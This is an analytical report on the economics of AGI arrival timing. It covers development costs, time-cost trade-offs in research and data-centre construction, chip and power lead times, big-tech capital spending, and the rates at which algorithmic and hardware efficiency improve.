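# The cost of developing AGI sooner or later, and the value of an earlier or later arrival

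## Arrival date, cost and value: the terms of the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, so far hypothetical on most definitions, that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build one, and they and the governments that oversee them have some control over how fast the work goes. Going faster costs more money, because a developer who wants AGI a year earlier has to buy chips at this year's prices and run experiments side by side that could have followed one another. An earlier arrival also has value, because whatever good AGI does begins sooner. But it may be less safe, because a developer in a hurry has less time to find out how the system will behave.

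Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* describes an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He said that people used to ask how long it would take to reach AGI but should now ask how much it would cost, since anyone with the money for enough computing power could build it today. That is probably too strong, because nobody can buy more chips than the world's factories have made, and he assumes that computing power is the only thing missing. But the question of timing requires only the weaker claim that, within limits, more money brings the date forward.

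### What arrives, and when

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI similarly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for them with the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people.

The choice of definition can move the arrival date by years. A standard that requires parity across the whole range of abilities fails a system that knows far more than any person but cannot store long-term memories. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), AI systems evaluated in 2025 failed the well-educated-adult test in this way. Someone with a looser standard could say that AGI had already arrived. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that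 definitions built on "cognitive tasks" leave out physical ones such as walking. This omission matters for the benefits because software that can design a house still needs a person or machine to lay the bricks.

The arrival date is the time at which AGI is first available for use. Wide deployment comes later, perhaps much later, because institutions such as hospitals and ministries take time to change their procedures. Developers pay most of the development cost before the arrival date, while most of the benefit comes after adoption. AGI may arrive through a series of advances and gradual deployments rather than on a single date. Bostrom (2026) acknowledges this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but assumes a single launch date for simplicity. This report does the same because it makes the arithmetic possible.

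### Training, computation and their price

Developers make current general-purpose AI systems by training neural networks, which consist of many simple units linked by connections that each carry a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further to refine it for particular uses.

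Computation is the amount of arithmetic involved, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn computation into dollars with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a run needs 10²⁵ operations and uses chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 25% utilisation. It will take about 11 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $22 million.

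Two kinds of progress reduce that cost. Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find methods that reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, improves with better chips. The two gains multiply, so if a year of research halves the computation needed and a dollar buys a third more of it, the $22 million run costs about $8 million a year later.

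### Three meanings of development cost

An estimate of the cost of AGI may refer to the final training run, one developer's whole programme, or the whole field's spending up to the arrival date, and these amounts differ widely.

The final training run produces the finished model. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, estimates the cost of this run, it leaves out the experimental runs that developers use to prepare for it. Those experiments account for most of the expense. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs for released models. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Three firms are a small sample and the error bars are wide, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to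 be the main expense.

The cost of one developer's whole programme includes all of that plus salaries, data, buildings and failed models. Spending is growing fast, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for computing alone in 2026 at about $50 billion. Some of this money brings in revenue during development, because the same chips also serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took under a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026.

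The field's total spending is the sum of what every developer spends, including those who lose. It can't be calculated simply by multiplying the leader's spending by the number of firms. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can skip much of the costly exploration because they can read what the leaders publish, train on the output of the leaders' models, or learn that something is possible. The evidence from their three firms neither confirms nor refutes this.

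A change in the arrival date can affect these costs differently. In a hypothetical case, one developer could reach AGI in 2032, or in 2036 if it went more slowly, while its rivals carried on as before.

| Spending up to arrival (invented figures) | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| The developer's whole programme, including that run | $80 billion | $50 billion |
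| All other developers | $120 billion | $250 billion |
| The whole field | $200 billion | $300 billion |

Waiting cuts the cost of the final run by four fifths. It also cuts the cost of the developer's programme, because by 2036 the firm can use methods and chips that others have paid to improve. But the field as a whole has spent 50% more by then, so waiting makes AGI more expensive for the world even though the developer pays less.

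Costs and benefits must therefore cover the same people. A company deciding how fast to go compares the cost of its own programme with its expected profit, but a government deciding for a whole society has to compare something closer to the field's total cost with the benefit to everyone. An argument that compares the benefit to all humanity with the cost of one training run will make almost any speed-up look worthwhile.

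### Later money and later people

Discounting converts future sums into present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 due next year has a present value of about $95, since $95 invested at 5% grows to about $100. A benefit that recurs every year forever has a finite present value, equal to the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so $120 billion a year at 3% is worth $4 trillion. Discounting money is justified because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. That reason doesn't apply to lives or happiness, so discounting them rests on pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it happens later. Many philosophers reject that preference, and the best date for AGI to arrive can depend on whether it is accepted.

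The value of an earlier or later arrival also depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, while the impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. Both views count the loss to a woman of eighty who may miss the benefits of AGI entirely if it arrives ten years later. The views differ on extinction, where the person-affecting view counts mainly the remaining lives of those who die, and the impersonal view adds everyone who would have been born afterwards, for as long as humanity might have lasted.

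In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) make a similar distinction between the aim that civilisation should eventually reach its full potential and the aim that progress should come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. They write that how much weight each aim deserves depends on the values of whoever is judging.

### The argument for an earlier arrival

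The case for hurrying rests on four premises.

1. AGI would yield a large yearly benefit.
2. Earlier arrival adds benefit that a later arrival cannot make up.
3. The extra cost of hurrying is smaller than that added benefit.
4. Hurrying does not worsen the outcome by enough to cancel what is left.

If all four hold, an earlier date is better than a later one. The words "what is left" matter because the cost and the harm can each be smaller than the benefit but together outweigh it. For example, arriving a year earlier might add benefits worth 100, cost an extra 60 and do 60 worth of harm to the outcome.

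Bostrom and colleagues assume a strong version of the claim that AGI would bring large benefits each year. They picture cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including research, and growth rates that plausibly rise by several orders of magnitude. They present this openly as an assumption and don't try to prove it. A sceptic could accept that AGI would be useful but think that firms will take decades to adopt it, or that physical work will hold back everything else. The first years after arrival would then bring little benefit, so there would be little to gain from an earlier arrival.

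The premise that a later arrival cannot make up the loss is easy to overlook. A vaccine that comes a year late does not bring back the people who died waiting, but a bridge that will stand for eighty years from the day it opens still gives eighty years of crossings if it opens a year late. Denying the premise means treating AGI like the bridge, so that what matters is reaching it, and a delay postpones the good years but leaves about the same number of them. Someone who takes the impersonal view and does not discount will find this attractive, but someone who is eighty, and may not live to see a later arrival, will not.

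Anyone who denies that hurrying gains more than it costs must think that money buys very little time. This could be true if chip factories take years to build however much is spent, or if each research result depends on the one before. At the other extreme, hurrying may add nothing to the cost or even reduce it. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls a meeting in the early 1960s at which General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that there was no trade-off between speed and cost because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer attributes this to overheads, which accumulate for as long as a project lasts. He accepts that speeding up a slow project can save money, but thinks these savings run out past a certain speed.

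The fourth premise concerns how much the arrival date changes the danger from AGI, rather than how dangerous AGI is overall. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% whatever the date has good reason to dread AGI but only a weak reason to prefer it later, since an earlier arrival would bring the danger forward without increasing it. The reason to prefer a later arrival is much stronger for someone who puts the chance at 2% and thinks another year of safety work would halve it. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to expect the date to matter: developers who race to be first may invest less in safety research and refuse the delays needed to install and test methods of control.

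### The rule for the best date

The four premises can be used to judge whether one date is better than another, but not to decide how much to hurry. Economists of weapons development worked out a rule for that in the early 1960s, which is that a developer should keep hurrying until the cost of saving one more month equals what that month is worth.

An example by the economist Richard Nelson, which Scherer retells, illustrates the rule. An air force wants a new fighter and can build one or more prototypes, each costing $10 million and taking 20 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs a further $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, the further work takes $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, these fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, so the second prototype saves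 both time and money, much as General Schriever would have expected. Further prototypes save time but raise the expected cost. A third saves about 4.3 months for an extra $2.8 million, or roughly $650,000 a month, and a fourth saves about 2.6 months at roughly $2.2 million a month. If the air force values each month saved at $1 million, it should build three.

Scherer's complaint about this example is that it treats delay as a fine of so much a month. A finished project opens a stream of benefits, and what delay costs is the part of the stream that would have flowed in the meantime. He therefore chooses the completion date T that makes the following as large as possible:

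∫ v(t)·e^(−rt) dt, taken from T to H, minus C(T)

Here v(t) is the size of the benefit at time t, r is the discount rate, H is the last date the decision-maker cares about, and C(T) is the cost of finishing by T, which rises faster and faster as T gets earlier. The best date is where −C′(T) = v(T)·e^(−rT). The left side is the cost of finishing slightly sooner and the right side is the discounted benefit of the time saved, so a larger benefit justifies an earlier date. The formula also includes the second premise of the argument for hurrying, that a month lost to delay is never recovered, because H stays fixed when T changes.

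The value of finishing research a month earlier depends on what happens afterward. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that divides its chips between research and customers, and defines this value as what the earlier finish adds to customers' services. The value is large if the chips that research no longer needs can serve customers immediately. If they cannot, customers gain only an earlier improvement in quality, and the value is much smaller.

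An example with invented numbers shows how the rule applies to AGI. Suppose AGI would bring in $10 billion a month for ever, starting on arrival. Making it arrive one month sooner costs $2 billion, a second month costs another $4 billion, and each further month costs $2 billion more than the last. The fifth month costs $10 billion and just breaks even, so under the rule the speed-up should stop there. Arriving five months sooner costs $30 billion in total and brings in $50 billion, for a gain of $20 billion.

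Suppose now that an unhurried launch carries no risk, but each month saved adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the whole stream. The stream amounts to $120 billion a year, which has a present value of $4 trillion at 3%, so each month saved adds an expected loss of $4 billion. That lowers the value of a month saved from $10 billion to $6 billion. The gain from the five-month plan falls from $20 billion to zero, and the best plan is now to save three months, for a gain of $6 billion.

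If each month of haste added a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the expected loss would be $10 billion a month, and spending money to speed up AGI would not be worthwhile. That break-even quarter point is the 3% discount rate divided by twelve. It doesn't depend on the size of the benefit, because doubling the benefit doubles both the value of the month gained and the value of everything put at risk. So on these assumptions, a critic who thinks haste adds more risk than that has no reason to change their mind because of a higher estimate of what AGI would be worth each year. The example counts only money and leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill and the people who would die waiting for AGI.

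## Why hurrying research and construction costs more

The rule for the best date gives a sensible answer only if each further month saved costs more than the one before. If each month cost less than the last, a developer that gained by saving the first would gain more by saving the next, and would have no reason to stop. Economists call the relation between a project's duration and its cost, when its scope is fixed, the time-cost trade-off. There are good theoretical reasons to expect each month saved to cost more than the last, but the evidence is more mixed. In one large study, most projects would have cost less if they had gone faster.

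### Ten approaches, together or in turn

Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) derived the trade-off from uncertainty alone. He had in mind problems like Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament, in which Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials. Researchers can list many approaches to such a problem, and each will probably fail, but they need only one to succeed. For an AI developer, an approach might be a new way of training a neural network, tried out on a small model. Denain and Wu estimate that experiments like this, rather than final training runs, use most of the research computing.

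In the basic model, every approach costs M, takes one period, and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. With N approaches, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Scherer's example has ten approaches with a 0.20 chance each. All ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the chance of overall success is 89%. That holds whether the team runs the approaches together or one after another, provided it is willing to go through the whole list. But the cost differs. A team that runs all ten at once pays for ten and has its answer after one period, while a team that tries them in turn can stop at the first success. It always pays for the first approach. It pays for the second only if the first fails (probability 0.8), for the third only if the first two fail (0.64), and so on. The expected number of approaches it pays for is therefore

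1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 4.5

Each approach takes one period, so the expected time is also about 4.5 periods. Running all the approaches at once saves about 3.5 periods but more than doubles the expected cost, without changing the chance of success.

The team could also work in batches. Scherer's formula gives these results for the same ten approaches:

| Approaches run at once | Expected time (periods) | Expected cost (multiples of M) | Extra cost per period saved, against the row above |
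|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.46 | 4.46 | – |
| 2 | 2.48 | 4.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 6.64 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.3 |

On a graph of cost against time, these points form a convex curve, nearly flat for slow projects and very steep for fast ones. The first step is cheap because a team running two approaches at once pays for an unnecessary one only if the other succeeds. By the last step, most of the money goes to approaches that turn out to be unnecessary. The tenth approach is needed only if the other nine all fail, which happens about 13% of the time, and there is little waiting time left to cut.

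How many approaches a team should run at once depends on what success is worth in each period, which Scherer calls the depth of the benefit stream. The team should run two at a time if having the answer one period sooner is worth half of M, five if it is worth five times M, and all ten only if it is worth more than about ten times M. People who expect AGI to bring enormous yearly benefits therefore have a reason to favour a lot of parallel research, even though much of it will prove unnecessary.

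The US government reasoned this way during the Second World War. Scherer wrote in 2011 that the atomic bomb programme began with five methods of producing fissile material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production.

Hurrying also raises costs more when a team wants to be nearly sure of success. For a 99% chance of success, doing the work in one period costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading it over 25. For a 50% chance, it costs only about 1.4 times as much, because the team has fewer things to try and would have saved less by stopping after an early success.

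The exact schedule matters much less than the general pace. With 60 approaches, each with a 0.05 chance of success, and six periods, the cheapest plan starts with six approaches and builds up to 17 in the last period, because an early success would make the remaining approaches unnecessary. This plan is only 3.3% cheaper than running ten approaches in every period.

In his later paper, Scherer asked how much a research programme gains by holding some approaches back. He gave each approach a 1% chance of success and let the programme choose the most profitable number. In one of his cases, a one-year programme would run 108 approaches and have a 66% chance of success. A two-year programme would plan up to 174 and have an 83% chance, with an expected duration of 1.42 years. The second year raised profits substantially, but a third or fourth added little. This suggests that leaving no time at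 all to react to results is costly, and that a developer can leave enough time while still working quickly.

### Where the trade-off weakens

Scherer then relaxed his assumptions. If some approaches are more promising than others, a team that tries them one at a time can start with the best and finish sooner on average. Hurrying therefore saves less time, but the curve relating cost to time keeps its shape.

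Scherer allowed that doing some work in parallel, rather than strictly in turn, might save both time and money. Researchers who work side by side may give each other ideas, and competition between teams may make them try harder. Some equipment or specialists may also be affordable only for a programme above a certain size. Scherer doubted that such effects could outweigh the cost of haste along the whole curve, but he admitted that there was little evidence.

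The basic model may overstate the waste in running AI experiments at the same time, because a second success can also be useful. A second working lamp filament adds little unless it burns longer than the first, but a developer can often combine two training methods that each improve an AI system.

In Richard Nelson's fighter aircraft example, building two prototypes at once saved both time and money compared with building one and accepting it however badly it turned out. Scherer considered an air force that starts a second prototype only if the first disappoints, and a third only if the second does. Compared with building two at once, this lowers the expected cost from $88 million to $80.4 million and raises the expected time from 50.8 months to 65.7. So the trade-off between time and cost, which Nelson's example seemed to contradict, holds when the air force can wait for results.

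### Crowded laboratories and lost lessons

Haste can be expensive even when everyone knows which approach will work. In *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) treat a project as a distance that a firm has to travel before it collects a prize. Spending more moves the firm faster, but with diminishing returns, as when a tenth engineer on a task adds less than the second did. The firm may also have a fixed running cost for as long as it keeps the project open.

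Some invented numbers show how these two features interact. Suppose keeping a project open costs $1 million a month, the distance is 10, and monthly progress equals the square root of the firm's other spending that month, in millions of dollars. Finishing in T months then costs T + 100/T million dollars. A project that takes 20 months costs $25 million, and one that takes ten costs only $20 million, because the firm pays the overhead for half as long. Halving the time again, to five months, raises the cost to $25 million, and halving it once more raises it to $42.5 million. Plotted against time, the cost forms a U with its lowest point at ten months. In this example, General Schriever's claim that the quickest way is also the cheapest holds only when the project would otherwise take longer than that.

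Finishing sooner has two benefits in Grossman and Shapiro's model, since the firm gets the prize earlier and also stops paying for the research.

Duplicated work is another expense. In his 2011 paper, Scherer simulated the choice of research projects as throws at a dartboard with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff. A second dart in the same cell earned nothing. When he threw 100 darts at random, about 36 landed in cells that another dart had already hit. Teams that choose their projects secretly and at the same time can waste effort in the same way, and they waste more if they agree on what is promising. Putting the teams under one management may not solve the problem. Scherer thought that such teams tend to follow the approach their senior scientists favour, which leaves out unconventional approaches and lowers the chance that any team will succeed.

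A hurried team also loses the chance to learn from failure. Suppose the researchers trying the ten approaches learn enough from each failure to raise the next approach's chance of success by five percentage points, so that the chances run from 0.20 to 0.65. A team working in turn would expect to pay for about 3.4 approaches instead of 4.5, and its overall chance of success would rise to more than 99%. A team running all ten at once learns nothing until they are finished, so it still pays for ten and has an 89% chance. This kind of learning is probably common in machine learning research, because the result of one experiment often determines which one is worth running next.

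### What finished projects show

The trade-off between speed and cost is hard to measure because nobody runs the same project at two speeds to compare the costs. Comparing long projects with short ones can mislead, because difficult projects take longer and also need more people. *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) analysed records of research that US defence contractors carried out on their own initiative. Among basic research projects, those that lasted 1% longer used about 1.27% more labour in total, but this doesn't show that the contractors would have saved labour by hurrying.

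Software seems closer to AI, but one well-known claim about hurrying software projects rests on weak evidence. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* defends a "fourth-power law", under which halving a project's schedule multiplies the effort by sixteen. QSM once ran a test that found an average exponent of about 3.6, which seemed to support the law. Several years later, critics pointed out that the productivity figures in the test came from the law. QSM conceded the point but kept the law, saying it worked in practice.

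Other researchers estimated how the cost of a given project would change with its speed. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied 29 product innovations to learn why the trade-off between time and cost was steeper for some than for others, and how quickly firms should have worked to earn the most profit. Their answer to the second question depends on managers' estimates of what faster projects would have cost. Managers know their own projects well, but they were estimating costs for schedules their firms never tried.

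Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, looked at 20 projects in which firms set up factories abroad using American technology, and found the usual trade-off, with faster projects costing more. He measured it as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which cost rises when a project takes 1% less time. The elasticities were higher for technology that nobody had yet used commercially, for large projects and for larger firms. Twenty projects are a small sample, but frontier AI development has all three features, so if Teece's pattern carries over, hurrying AI should be unusually expensive.

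Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, found contrary evidence when they estimated the trade-off between speed and cost for 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. On average, finishing a project a month sooner would have cut its cost by $6.3 million. About 88% of the projects would have cost less if finished faster, and only 12% showed the usual trade-off. They conclude that the trade-off is less common than other researchers had assumed. Firms handled speed more efficiently when they were larger, had more experienced managers, invested more in research, or worked in richer and more stable countries. Most of these projects seem to have been on the slow side of the U, where poor management and political trouble waste both time and money.

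AI development resembles both kinds of project. The research is uncertain and new, so Scherer's model and Teece's findings are the better guides to it. Building data centres is more like building oil and gas facilities, since both need a lot of capital, many contractors and official permission, and neither earns anything until it is running. Data centre construction probably has some slack too. According to Epoch AI, Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while such projects typically take one to two years.

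But I don't expect the savings in oil and gas to extend very far to AI. A project that would be cheaper if it finished a month sooner wouldn't necessarily keep getting cheaper as it sped up further, and AI developers are already in a hurry. Also, one oil company that speeds up one project has little effect on the price of steel or drilling rigs, but when all the large AI developers speed up together, they compete for the same chips, electricity and builders.

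### Chips, buildings and power

Economists call the extra expense of expanding capacity quickly an adjustment cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of computing capacity costs $10 billion, and that adding x units in one year costs a further x² billion dollars in overtime, premium prices and mistakes. Adding ten units evenly over ten years costs $110 billion. Adding them over five years costs $120 billion, over two years $150 billion, and in one year $200 billion. Costs rise with haste in the same way as in Scherer's model, even though this example involves no uncertainty.

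Hurrying costs more partly because a data centre needs several things at once, and the slowest of them sets the opening date. If the building takes 18 months, the chips and memory six, and the connection to the electricity grid 36, paying the builders double to finish in a year would not make the data centre open any sooner. The developer would have to pay to shorten the wait for the grid instead. Once that wait is down to 18 months, the developer has to pay to speed up the building as well, so each further month saved costs more.

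Epoch AI estimated these waits, or lead times, using figures from mid-2025. The larger the expansion, the further back along the supply chain a developer has to go.

| What the developer has to wait for | Scale of spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
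| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes so long mainly because the machines, most of which come from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Staff then have to install them and get the rate of faulty chips low enough. For a new factory, construction alone takes about three years, judging by the plant that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building in Arizona, and permits can add more time. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI's shorter estimate assumes that demand from AI will remove some of the obstacles.

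Epoch AI concludes from these figures that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time, though it could add as little as four months. If the mid-2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves that date to about 2035. Spending does not yet show this slowdown. OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025, and its commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion. But the $50 billion measures commitments rather than working chips, and the longest waits in the table apply to larger expansions.

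Money cannot remove some delays. If ASML has not yet built a machine, no buyer can get it tomorrow at any price. Similarly, in Scherer's model of research, a team that runs ten thousand approaches at once still waits one period for the results. Near such a limit, the cost curve becomes vertical because extra spending saves no more time.

Spending is more effective if it starts early. A developer that wants a factory in 2030 can order the machines and apply for permits now, before it knows whether it will need them. Epoch AI suggests that a government-backed crash programme might shorten the waits considerably, but adds that there is little evidence on how much time extra investment would save. That is a serious gap, because the cost of bringing AGI forward by a year depends largely on the answer.

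A single developer can also get chips sooner by outbidding its rivals for existing ones, but then somebody else has to wait longer. When chip factories are at full capacity, a bidding war raises prices without producing more chips. One developer may therefore find it much easier to buy speed than the whole field would.

The sums involved are now very large. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year changed as follows:

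| Planned capital spending for 2026 | In January | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals include data centres that serve ordinary customers, and Amazon's figure covers the whole company, so they don't measure the cost of developing AGI. Some of the 84% increase in spending may also reflect higher prices rather than more computing.

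Late supply can hold back spending even when a company is able and willing to pay. In July Microsoft planned to spend $175 billion, but by October it had cut this by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

Finance may become a limit too. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on the Turkish site Hisse.net, puts the four companies' investment in the first nine months of 2026 at $497 billion, nearly equal to the $498 billion in cash that their operations produced. A year earlier, their operations had produced $144 billion more than they invested. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Companies that have used up their own cash have to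 raise money from outsiders to accelerate further, and lenders usually want a higher return as the risk grows.

Investors also have a reason to go slowly, similar to the case for trying approaches in turn. If they expand in steps, they can stop after the first disappointing one, before paying for the whole expansion. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. GATE, an economic model of AI investment, implies that spending $25 trillion at once would be optimal, but Epoch AI doubts this and expects investors to expand about tenfold at a time, checking the returns after each step.

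## Why the same capability gets cheaper each year

Even a developer with no shortage of engineers, chips or builders could save money by waiting, because better methods and better chips make the same training run cheaper every year. If AGI needs a fixed amount of computation with today's methods, the cost of its final training run at a later date T is

cost at T = F ÷ (A × P)

Here F is the computation needed at today's efficiency, A is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has improved by date T, and P is the number of operations a dollar buys at that date.

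Suppose the training run would cost $100 billion today, and each year algorithmic efficiency improves threefold and hardware price-performance 1.3-fold. The cost then falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, to about $26 billion after one year and $6.6 billion after two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same two rates. At that pace, better algorithms alone would reduce the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to train a given model from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024.

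### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. On this measure, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years that include one big switch are weak evidence of a trend, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a slower rate for earlier chips, a doubling about every two years.

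Some past gains can't continue for long. Chips work faster when they store each number with fewer digits, and using fewer digits has made them ten times faster, but each number needs at least one binary digit.

Chip prices also cover only part of the cost of computation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. If servers become a third cheaper per unit of computation and other costs stay the same, the total cost falls by only 20%.

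### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Turning such comparisons into a yearly rate requires separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

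capability = k × log(computation) + b

where k is how much the score rises with extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share the same methods and data but differ in computation. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

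This estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. The two older Llama families, with k at 0.18 and 0.20, imply a four- or fivefold yearly gain. The Llama 3.1 family, with k at 0.12, implies about a twentyfold gain. Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues report a full range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

Other estimates are just as far apart. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably produced less than a tenfold gain in total, or about 30% a year. That figure excludes the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's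 language models.

The gap is so wide partly because the two estimates cover different things. MIRI's estimate includes the later stages of training, while the 30% figure excludes them, along with better data and engineering that gets more out of the chips. MIRI also measures how cheaply newer models match older ones. A developer that is catching up can train on a leader's output, and may also aim its training at the published tests.

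Another difficulty is that the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that an earlier study had found for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had less than a twofold effect. Even after they allowed for methods they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

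They found much of the missing gain by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that it began to replace in 2017. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gave a ratio of about 350. Together with other changes, this could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had only 29 million weights.

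If they are right, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading, because one algorithm's advantage over another can grow with scale even if neither changes. A developer that adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to make algorithmic progress every year if the comparison was always with the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a newer kind of transformer that gains 63% a year relative to the LSTM but nothing relative to an ordinary transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. Developers already use transformers, so further savings depend on improvements they have not yet made.

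Better training data also helps make the same capability cheaper. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and training text of 2019 with those of the mid-2020s and found that most of the gain came from better text. They call it naive, however, to conclude that work on the designs was much less important. Better text can be expensive. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts, which the cost formula leaves out because it counts only computation.

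One example suggests that training costs fall more slowly than the usual estimates imply. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that his program nanochat could train a model to match it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this 600-fold fall as a check on its own estimates. The fall averages about 2.5-fold a year, including the effects of chips, methods and data. At 3.9-fold a year, the cost would have fallen to about $3. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so methods that help more at larger scale would have reduced its training cost less.

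### The price of a test score

The cost of using a finished model has fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what users paid to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The data for a software engineering test were too sparse to establish that the price fell.

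Competition can lower prices by cutting profit margins, even without technical progress. To allow for this, researchers looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, where margins should be thin, and then removed the effect of cheaper chips. That left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

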